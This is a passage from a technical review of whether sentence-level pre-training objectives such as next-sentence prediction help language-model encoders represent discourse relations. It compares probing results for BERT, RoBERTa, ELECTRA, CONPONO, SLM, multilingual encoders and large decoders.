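The second classifier seems to have relied almost entirely on the connective, even though it was a BERT-large trained with NSP and could read both arguments. When Kurfalı and Östling always inserted "but", it labelled nearly everything as comparison. The scores of about 40 must therefore come mostly from the connectives that the language models chose.

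These results still fall well short of showing that the models followed the events, because word pairs such as "rain" and "wet" could help a model choose "so". The language models' first choices also matched the annotators' class only 35 to 48 per cent of the time, while always inserting "and" would have matched it 53 per cent of the time. Token-level training produces some information about discourse relations, but judging by these tests, models could still represent a good deal more.

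Other token-level models show similarly mixed results. *Is Incoherence Surprising?* (2021) reports that two transformer language models easily detected when a connective was replaced by one with the wrong meaning. They did worse at identifying how a text should refer back to a person or thing, a task closer to the pronoun example.

*WUGNECTIVES* (Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues, 2025) reversed the problem by testing what 17 open language models could infer from connectives about things with invented names, so that world knowledge couldn't help. For example, if someone prefers Wugsville to Daxburgh even though they dislike islands, Wugsville must be an island. Models generally did better than chance with causal and temporal connectives, but all of them stayed at chance with concessive ones such as "even though". Models tuned for reasoning did best overall. The results suggest that predicting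 tokens teaches some connectives much better than others, though they don't transfer directly to encoders because the models tested were decoders.

### Information that the loss does not reward

The third premise, that an encoder keeps little beyond what its loss rewards, is false for many properties. Ravichander and colleagues' models encoded verb tense even though their training task didn't require it, and a probe can estimate sentence length even from an untrained BERT. Sileo and colleagues found that a simple classifier could identify tense with 89 per cent accuracy from encoders trained only to predict discourse markers. This result is weaker evidence, because knowing the tense may help predict markers such as "previously", and the encoders started from pre-trained word vectors.

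These examples do not settle the question for discourse information. Tense is largely present in the verb, so an encoder only has to avoid losing it. But no single token contains the fact that the storm explains the train journey. Either the encoder or the probe has to combine the two sentences to infer this. A powerful probe might therefore succeed because it learned to relate sentences itself, even if the encoder did not.

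A narrower and therefore more plausible premise is that an encoder is unlikely to compute relations between sentences unless doing so helps reduce its loss. These relations help reduce the MLM loss whenever a hidden connective or pronoun depends on another sentence, and they also help BART restore the order of shuffled sentences. The narrower premise therefore does not imply that only sentence-level training can produce discourse information.

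### Weaker versions of the claim

A sentence-level loss could still help in more limited ways. It might help the encoder capture discourse relations it would otherwise miss. It might also make discourse information easier to extract, or make it available in [CLS] when it would otherwise be spread across the token vectors.

There is good reason to expect a sentence-level objective to have some effect. BERT's training averages the word-prediction loss and the sentence-pair loss separately before adding them, so the single label for a pair counts as much as all 77 word predictions together. One hidden connective has only a seventy-seventh of that weight. A task that requires relating sentences could therefore put much more pressure on the encoder to represent how they relate than MLM does.

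For two encoders trained on the same input, one with the sentence-level loss and one without it, the versions make different predictions.

| Effect of the sentence-level loss | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Necessary for discourse information | Without the loss, probes do no better than on an untrained encoder. |
| Makes the information stronger | With the loss, the best probe on token vectors scores higher, even with plenty of labelled examples. |
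| Makes it easier to read | Large probes with many examples score about the same on both encoders, but with the loss, small probes do better and the codelength is shorter. |
| Makes it available in [CLS] | The encoder with the loss leads when the probe reads [CLS], but not when it reads all the token vectors. |

If the loss only affects [CLS], fine-tuning should remove much of the difference, because it trains [CLS] for the new task. The gains should also depend on the type of loss, with NSP helping mainly on tasks that can be solved from topic and SOP on tasks where order matters. Neither directly trains an encoder to distinguish a nucleus from a satellite, so any gains on that task should be smaller.

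## Tests of the discourse claim

RoBERTa and ELECTRA, which were trained without a sentence-level loss, pass the same discourse tests as BERT and ALBERT, so an encoder doesn't need such a loss to represent discourse. It is less clear whether the loss makes discourse information stronger or just easier to read from [CLS], because few experiments compare training with and without it, and several of those start from an encoder that had already learned next-sentence prediction (NSP).

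### Seven released models

Koto and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They froze seven released models, trained a small classifier on the vectors from each layer, and averaged the results over three runs. Six of the models were base-size versions of BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, ELECTRA, GPT-2 and BART. The seventh was T5, a Google encoder-decoder that also learned by denoising. There were seven tasks:

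- Next sentence: pick the sentence that continues a passage from four candidates.
- Ordering: restore the order of three to seven shuffled sentences.
- Connective: choose which of 15 connectives joined two clauses or sentences.
- Nuclearity: decide which of two spans in an RST tree is the nucleus, or whether both are.
- Relation: choose the relation between two such spans from 18 labels.
- Segmentation: split a text into elementary discourse units.
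- Story ending: choose the better of two endings for a four-sentence story.

The table gives English scores from each model's best layer for each task, except for ELECTRA, whose scores all come from layer 10. For BART and T5, it covers only the encoder. Ordering scores are rank correlations, segmentation scores are F1, and the rest are accuracies.

| Model | Next sentence | Ordering | Connective | Nuclearity | Relation | Segmentation | Story ending |
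|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.25 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.37 | – | 0.50 |
| BERT | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| RoBERTa | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| ALBERT | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| ELECTRA | 0.97 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| GPT-2 | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| BART | 0.97 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
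| T5 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.74 |

Nearly all the models pick the next sentence easily, but they all struggle to put sentences in order. A five-sentence text gets a rank correlation of 0.4 if its first sentence is placed fourth and the others keep their order. Ordering scores fell further as the number of sentences grew.

RoBERTa, ELECTRA and GPT-2 had no sentence-level loss, yet a classifier using their vectors clearly beat guessing on all six tasks that have a guessing score. This is good evidence against the claim that encoders need such a loss. An untrained network as a baseline would make the evidence stronger, because some of the accuracy must come from single words. RoBERTa's first layer, where vectors have taken in little context, already scores 0.72 on nuclearity and 0.55 on relations. Its best layers score only 0.07 and 0.06 higher.

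BERT beats RoBERTa on connectives, nuclearity and relations, although RoBERTa had ten times as much training text, so the amount of text can't explain BERT's lead. NSP might explain it, but ELECTRA comes within 0.02 of BERT on all three tasks without NSP. Model size also affects the scores. BERT-large, trained with the same objectives and text as BERT-base, scores 0.63 on connectives and 0.68 on relations.

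### How the overall ranking depends on one task

Koto and colleagues name RoBERTa and the BART encoder as the best models overall. They rescaled the scores on each task to run from 0 to 1 across all models and layers, then averaged each layer's scores over the seven tasks. The same calculation on their published scores gives the following averages at each model's best layer.

| Model | All seven tasks | Without segmentation |
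|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| RoBERTa | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| BART, encoder | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| BERT | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| BART, decoder | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| GPT-2 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| ALBERT | 0.66 | 0.75 |

ELECTRA scores highest when models are compared at their best layers. RoBERTa and BART's encoder do well at almost every depth, which is probably why they look best across all layers. Their lead over BERT comes from segmentation, the task of finding where clauses begin and end, which has little to do with how sentences relate. When segmentation is excluded, BERT matches RoBERTa, and BART's decoder slightly outscores its encoder.

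The three leading models were also trained on more text. Koto and colleagues list ELECTRA's training data as 16GB, but they used the public ELECTRA-Base++ checkpoint, which was trained on about ten times as much. RoBERTa's training data included news and stories, and most of the English tests use news or stories. More text is evidently not enough for good results, since T5 had the most and did poorly, though the T5 checkpoint they name is the small version, with only about 60 million parameters.

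BART is a poor test of whether encoders need training on sentence order, because its pre-training included restoring the order of shuffled sentences. GPT-2 is a poor test for a different reason, which is that its causal mask prevents each token from attending to later ones.

For tasks with two texts, Koto and colleagues gave the classifier the [CLS] vector from BERT and ALBERT, and an average of each text's token vectors from the other models. In BERT's last layers, [CLS] generally did better than averaging, whereas other researchers found the opposite on single-sentence tasks. We would expect this difference if NSP trains [CLS] to compare two segments.

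The ordering task uses averaged token vectors for every model, and ALBERT does surprisingly badly on it. Its score falls from 0.33 at layer 2 to 0.13 at layer 12, the lowest in the English tests, even though sentence-order prediction (SOP) trained it on order. ALBERT's segmentation performance also collapses in the last layers, so its token vectors may have lost much besides order. Still, the results for BERT and ALBERT fit the idea that a sentence-level loss mainly makes discourse information available in [CLS].

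Koto and colleagues repeated most of the tests in Chinese, German and Spanish, but only with BERT models. The best layers were similar across languages. Ordering scores were higher than in English, peaking at 0.45 in Chinese, 0.65 in German and 0.58 in Spanish, but the texts came from Wikipedia instead of news articles. These results give some evidence about where BERT holds discourse information, but they don't show whether another objective would have supplied it.

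### Continuing BERT's training with and without NSP

Shi and Demberg came closer to isolating the effect of the loss. They continued training the released BERT-base on *Wall Street Journal* articles, once with both of BERT's objectives and once with masked language modelling (MLM) alone. They then fine-tuned each version to sort implicit relations in the Penn Discourse Treebank (PDTB) into 11 types. They repeated the comparison with biomedical articles, testing one classifier fine-tuned on the PDTB and another fine-tuned on biomedical relations. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

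| Further pre-training | PDTB, first split | PDTB, second split | PDTB, cross-validation | Biomedical, fine-tuned on PDTB | Biomedical, fine-tuned on biomedical text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.13 | 53.30 | 49.30 | 44.79 | 63.02 |
| MLM | 53.39 | 51.28 | 49.32 | 43.99 | 65.02 |
| MLM + NSP | 54.82 | 53.23 | 49.35 | 45.19 | 66.04 |

Shi and Demberg conclude that NSP plays a role in BERT's success on this task. On the first split, the version with NSP leads by 1.4 points, or about 11 of the 780 test examples. On the second, it leads by 2.0 points, but only because further training with MLM alone made BERT worse; the version with NSP did no better than BERT with no extra training. In cross-validation, which tests on far more of the corpus, the three versions are within 0.05 points of one another.

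In the biomedical tests, the version with NSP scores 1.2 points higher than the version without it when both are fine-tuned on the PDTB, and 1.0 point higher when both are fine-tuned on biomedical text. With biomedical fine-tuning, two of the three points gained over the original BERT came from further MLM training without NSP.

Shi and Demberg report that most of these differences are statistically significant. For the two PDTB splits, though, they estimated the variation from five fine-tuning runs, which leaves out differences between pre-training runs and between sets of test examples.

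The scores for individual relations give little support to the idea that NSP teaches BERT what typically causes or follows an event. On the first split, F1 for cause went from 0.61 without NSP to 0.60 with it, and F1 for events in sequence fell from 0.41 to 0.33, though that relation had only 13 examples. Gains were clearer for contrast (0.51 to 0.55) and conjunction (0.49 to 0.53).

Both versions started from a BERT trained with NSP, so the experiment at most supports the claim that more NSP training slightly strengthens discourse information. The cross-validation result is evidence against even that claim.

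### RoBERTa on the same relations

Liu, Ou and colleagues (2020), in *On the Importance of Word and Sentence Representation Learning*, tested RoBERTa-base on the second PDTB split. It scored 49.8 per cent, below the 53.2 that Shi and Demberg reported for BERT. The lack of NSP in RoBERTa's pre-training may not explain the gap, because Liu and colleagues froze RoBERTa and trained only the layers on top of it, while Shi and Demberg fine-tuned all of BERT.

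Liu and colleagues closed the gap with one small change to the frozen RoBERTa model. They added trainable segment vectors, which BERT has and RoBERTa lacks, and accuracy rose from 49.8 to 55.9 per cent. Adding two more modules for comparing the arguments raised it to 58.1 per cent.

Liu and colleagues believe that the segment vectors help by marking which argument came first. That may be right, but RoBERTa already had position vectors and separators between the arguments to indicate this. The segment vectors were also the only trainable parameters at the encoder's input, so they may have worked as a very light form of fine-tuning. Training a single vector shared by both arguments would show whether distinguishing the arguments matters.

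Under either explanation, RoBERTa could classify implicit relations better than the fine-tuned BERT without being trained on a sentence-level loss, which is further evidence that such a loss is unnecessary. The result is compatible with the weaker idea that NSP makes discourse information easier to extract, since a classifier could not use the information in a frozen RoBERTa without help.

### Predicting nearby passages

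NSP and SOP are simple tasks, and a harder one might teach an encoder more. Iter, Guu and colleagues designed one called CONPONO, which they describe in *Pretraining with Contrastive Sentence Objectives Improves Discourse Performance of Language Models* (2020). The encoder reads an anchor passage of four sentences and has to find the passage that stands at a given distance k before or after it. For each candidate it computes

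f_k = exp(tᵀ W_k c)

where c is the vector for the anchor alone, t is the vector the encoder produces when it reads the anchor and the candidate together, and W_k is a learned matrix for that distance. The loss is the negative logarithm of the correct candidate's share of the total score.

Of the 32 candidates, one is correct, three come from elsewhere in the same document, and 28 come from other documents. Guessing gives a loss of ln 32 = 3.47. An encoder that recognises only topic can rule out the 28, which lowers the loss to ln 4 = 1.39. To get below 1.39, it has to distinguish passages of the same document by their position.

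Iter and colleagues trained the released BERT-base further with this loss and MLM. For comparison, they trained another copy with SOP on the same number of segment pairs. They tested both on DiscoEval, a set of seven tasks from *Evaluation Benchmarks and Learning Criteria for Discourse-Aware Sentence Representations* (Chen, Chu and Gimpel, 2019). DiscoEval keeps the encoder frozen and mostly uses logistic regression classifiers, because its designers found that more complex ones made comparisons noisier.

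The table shows accuracy on six of the tasks and the average of all seven. "Position" means finding where a displaced sentence belongs, and "pair order" means telling whether two sentences have been swapped.

| Encoder | Position | Pair order | Coherence | Explicit relations | Implicit relations | RST relations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 38.7 | 58.7 | 58.4 | 39.4 | 40.6 | 44.1 | 51.4 |
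| BERT-base, trained further with SOP | 53.7 | 72.0 | 71.9 | 42.7 | 40.5 | 63.8 | 60.6 |
| CONPONO, distances up to 2 | 60.7 | 76.8 | 72.9 | 42.9 | 44.9 | 63.1 | 63.0 |
| CONPONO, distance 1 only | 47.6 | 66.0 | 72.6 | 42.8 | 43.6 | 62.3 | 59.3 |
| CONPONO without MLM | 54.9 | 75.4 | 68.4 | 41.7 | 43.9 | 61.3 | 60.8 |
| CONPONO, passages read separately | 50.2 | 57.9 | 63.2 | 35.8 | 39.6 | 48.7 | 53.6 |

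CONPONO beats the SOP version by 7.0 points on position and 4.8 on pair order. On the three relation tasks, it scores 4.4 points higher on implicit relations, barely higher on explicit ones, and 0.7 points lower on RST relations. Iter and colleagues themselves note that it helps most with ordering.

Restricting CONPONO to the nearest passages produces the same split, lowering scores by more than ten points on each ordering task and by at most 1.3 points on the others. Encoding the anchor and candidate separately lowers scores on nearly every task, so much of the benefit seems to depend on attention between the two passages.

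Even the ordering scores may depend a good deal on shallow clues, since both CONPONO and BERT apparently rely on words such as "but" and "then". Iter and colleagues found that these words were 15 per cent more common in Wikipedia sentence pairs that only CONPONO ordered correctly than in the training data. They were 11 per cent more common in the pairs that only BERT ordered correctly.

RoBERTa does far worse here than in Koto and colleagues' tests. It averages 51.4, while the released BERT-base averages 57.7 and leads on every task. This may be because Iter and colleagues used a single pooled vector, which RoBERTa's pre-training had no loss to train, whereas Koto and colleagues averaged RoBERTa's token vectors. The BERT scores also come from Chen and colleagues, who combined several layers for some tasks and encoded the sentences differently, so the two models' scores are not fully comparable.

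The fairest comparison is therefore between CONPONO and the SOP version. It supports the claim that a demanding sentence-level loss makes information about order stronger or easier to read than a simple one does. We cannot tell how much either loss adds to MLM, because Iter and colleagues did not continue training a third copy of BERT with MLM alone.

### Restoring a whole shuffled text

Lee, Hudson and colleagues (2020) made the ordering task even harder in *SLM*. They put a special token in front of every sentence, shuffled the sentences in half of the training batches, and trained the model to restore the original order. A small decoder picks the sentences one at a time. At each step it compares its output w with the vectors C of the special tokens, and softmax(wCᵀ) gives the probability that each sentence comes next.

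The decoder doesn't receive the word vectors, so the encoder has to put any information about sentence order into the sentence tokens. Twenty sentences, the maximum for a text, can be arranged in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, so the correct order can carry up to 61 bits of information, compared with one bit for an SOP label.

After a million updates, this base-size model scored 72.4 on DiscoEval's position task and 84.1 on pair order, compared with CONPONO's 60.7 and 76.8. It also led on explicit relations, by 45.9 to 42.9, and on implicit relations, by 46.3 to 44.9. The large gains are again in ordering, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the position task is a simpler form of the model's pre-training task. The relation tasks are a better test of whether the model learned anything more general, and the gains on them are small.

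Lee and colleagues also ran one of the comparisons needed for a fair test of a sentence-level loss. They trained two models on the same kind of fully shuffled text, both with sentence tokens but only one with the ordering loss. The table includes two other settings for reference.

| Sequences shuffled | Ordering loss | SQuAD 1.1 (F1) | SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | MNLI | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | on | 91.2 | 83.4 | 86.1 | 92.9 |
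| all | off | 90.7 | 80.4 | 85.4 | 92.3 |
| half | on | 91.5 | 83.7 | 86.6 | 93.0 |
| none | off | 90.1 | 79.8 | 85.3 | 92.2 |

With the input held constant, the loss adds 3.0 points on SQuAD 2.0 and between 0.5 and 0.7 on the other three tests. This is the clearest evidence in any of these studies that a sentence-level loss itself can improve an encoder. However, the fine-tuned models use the sentence tokens directly, for example to predict which sentence contains an answer, which favours the model whose loss trained those tokens. Lee and colleagues also don't report DiscoEval scores for these variants, so the comparison can't show how much the loss improves the representation of discourse.

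They took a separate experiment as a sign that MLM learns little from sentence order. An ordinary MLM encoder trained on shuffled sentences scored 80.5 on SQuAD 2.0, while one trained on sentences in their original order scored 79.4. But the answer to a SQuAD question is usually a phrase in one sentence, and finding it seldom requires knowing which sentence came first. The encoder trained on the original order might still have done better on a test of discourse.

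### Trees in the attention weights

Most of these tests train a classifier, which could learn part of the task itself. Huber and Carenini (2022), in *Towards Understanding Large-Scale Discourse Structures in Pre-Trained and Fine-Tuned Language Models*, avoided this by building discourse trees from attention weights. They worked separately with each attention head, which is one of the parallel attention operations in a layer, and averaged its attention between each pair of discourse units in a document. They then used standard parsing algorithms to turn these averages into trees, assuming that units with strong attention between them belong close together.

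They compared the results with trees drawn by human annotators, in an RST corpus of news articles and in GUM, a collection of texts from 12 genres. "Spans" measures how well the groupings in the tree match the annotators' groupings, and "links" is the percentage of units attached to the right parent. Each score comes from the single head that did best on that measure.

| Source of the trees | RST corpus: spans | RST corpus: links | GUM: spans | GUM: links |
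|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, untrained | 25.5 | 13.3 | 23.2 | 12.4 |
| BERT-base | 35.7 | 45.3 | 33.0 | 45.2 |
| BART-large encoder | 39.1 | 41.7 | 31.8 | 41.8 |
| Fixed pattern (right-branching tree or simple chain) | 9.3 | 40.4 | 9.4 | 41.7 |
| Parser trained on the same corpus | 72.0 | 71.2 | 58.6 | 56.7 |

Pre-training clearly changes the trees, since BERT scores about 10 points higher on spans and more than 30 points higher on links than the untrained network. The link scores are weaker evidence of structure than the span scores, because attaching every unit to the one before it scores almost as well as BERT and about the same as BART. The models' trees also resemble these chains more than they resemble the annotators' trees. The span scores are still far below those of a trained parser.

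Fine-tuning made little difference. BERT's span score on the RST corpus fell from 35.7 to 34.8 after fine-tuning on MNLI, while BART's rose from 39.1 to 40.9 after fine-tuning on news summaries. Mostly the same heads produced the good trees before and after fine-tuning, which suggests that the models learn the structure in pre-training and keep it through fine-tuning.

Huber and Carenini's results support the claim that pre-trained encoders capture some of the structure of whole documents. The results can't show whether this requires a sentence-level objective, because BERT was trained on next-sentence prediction and BART on restoring the order of shuffled sentences. An obvious next step would be to run the same procedure on RoBERTa, which was trained without a sentence-level objective.

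### Multilingual encoders

Multilingual models offer another comparison between encoders with and without NSP. In *Probing Multilingual Language Models for Discourse* (2021), Kurfalı and Östling fine-tuned several of them on English discourse relations, then tested them in English and in languages absent from the fine-tuning data. Multilingual BERT was pre-trained with MLM and NSP, while XLM-100 and the two versions of XLM-R, a multilingual RoBERTa, were pre-trained with MLM only. The table gives accuracy for RST relations and F1 for the PDTB's four classes of implicit relations.

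| Encoder | Objective | Parameters | RST, English | RST, other languages | PDTB, English | PDTB, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | MLM + NSP | 177M | 66.7 | 42.8 | 53.6 | 39.9 |
| XLM-100 | MLM | 570M | 63.8 | 36.7 | 54.6 | 38.7 |
| XLM-R base | MLM | 270M | 69.8 | 49.4 | 61.8 | 48.8 |
| XLM-R large | MLM | 550M | 72.9 | 53.5 | 65.4 | 52.3 |

XLM-R does best throughout without a sentence-level loss, which is more evidence against the claim that encoders need one. But it was trained on 2.5 terabytes of web text, so its lead over multilingual BERT is little evidence about the effect of NSP.

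Multilingual BERT and XLM-100 are a closer match, because both were trained on Wikipedia in about 100 languages. BERT leads on RST relations by 2.9 points in English and 6.1 in other languages. It has less than a third of XLM-100's parameters, so greater size can't explain the lead. The two models score about the same on implicit PDTB relations. These results modestly support the idea that NSP strengthens some discourse information. But NSP is only one possible cause, because the models also have different vocabularies, and Kurfalı and Östling fine-tuned XLM-100 with a quarter of the learning rate they used for BERT.

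### Large language models

Results from larger models suggest that left-to-right prediction is a better way to learn about discourse than GPT-2's weak results might imply. *Probing LLMs for Multilingual Discourse Generalization Through a Unified Label Set* (Eichin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 decoders, including models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Aya families. It used about 224,000 discourse relations in 13 languages and mapped the labels of several annotation schemes onto one set of 17.

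The probe uses attention weights instead of token vectors. For every head, it takes the largest attention weight within the first text span, within the second, and between the two. A small network then predicts the relation from these numbers. The words are not part of the probe's input, so it can't directly memorise that "because" signals a cause, although a head that responds to "because" could still reveal the relation.

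Accuracy rose with model size in the Llama and Qwen families, and multilingual training also helped. A probe on the 3-billion-parameter Llama reached 49.1 per cent, and the best probe, on the 35-billion-parameter Aya-23, reached about 58 per cent. Eichin and colleagues compared these scores with DisCoDisCo, an earlier system for classifying discourse relations, which they built on XLM-R base and fine-tuned on all the data at once. It scored 47.9 per cent. This is a rather weak baseline, because separate versions of the system for each dataset averaged nearly 18 points more and beat every probe.

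In Aya-23, accuracy climbed quickly through the early layers and levelled off around layers 10 to 15. For some languages, including Turkish and Thai, it then dropped sharply before recovering at the last layer. Relations such as contrast and concession were among the easiest to identify, while explanation and evaluation stayed hard at every layer. Eichin and colleagues suggest that relations like explanation require more implicit reasoning. The data also mix explicit and implicit relations, so part of the difference could come from how often a connective marks each type of relation.

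These decoders reached such scores without labels for pairs of segments in pre-training. Predicting the next token can therefore supply usable information about discourse, at least in models far larger than GPT-2. These results don't show whether an encoder the size of BERT could learn as much from tokens alone, since the decoders were larger and trained on far more text.
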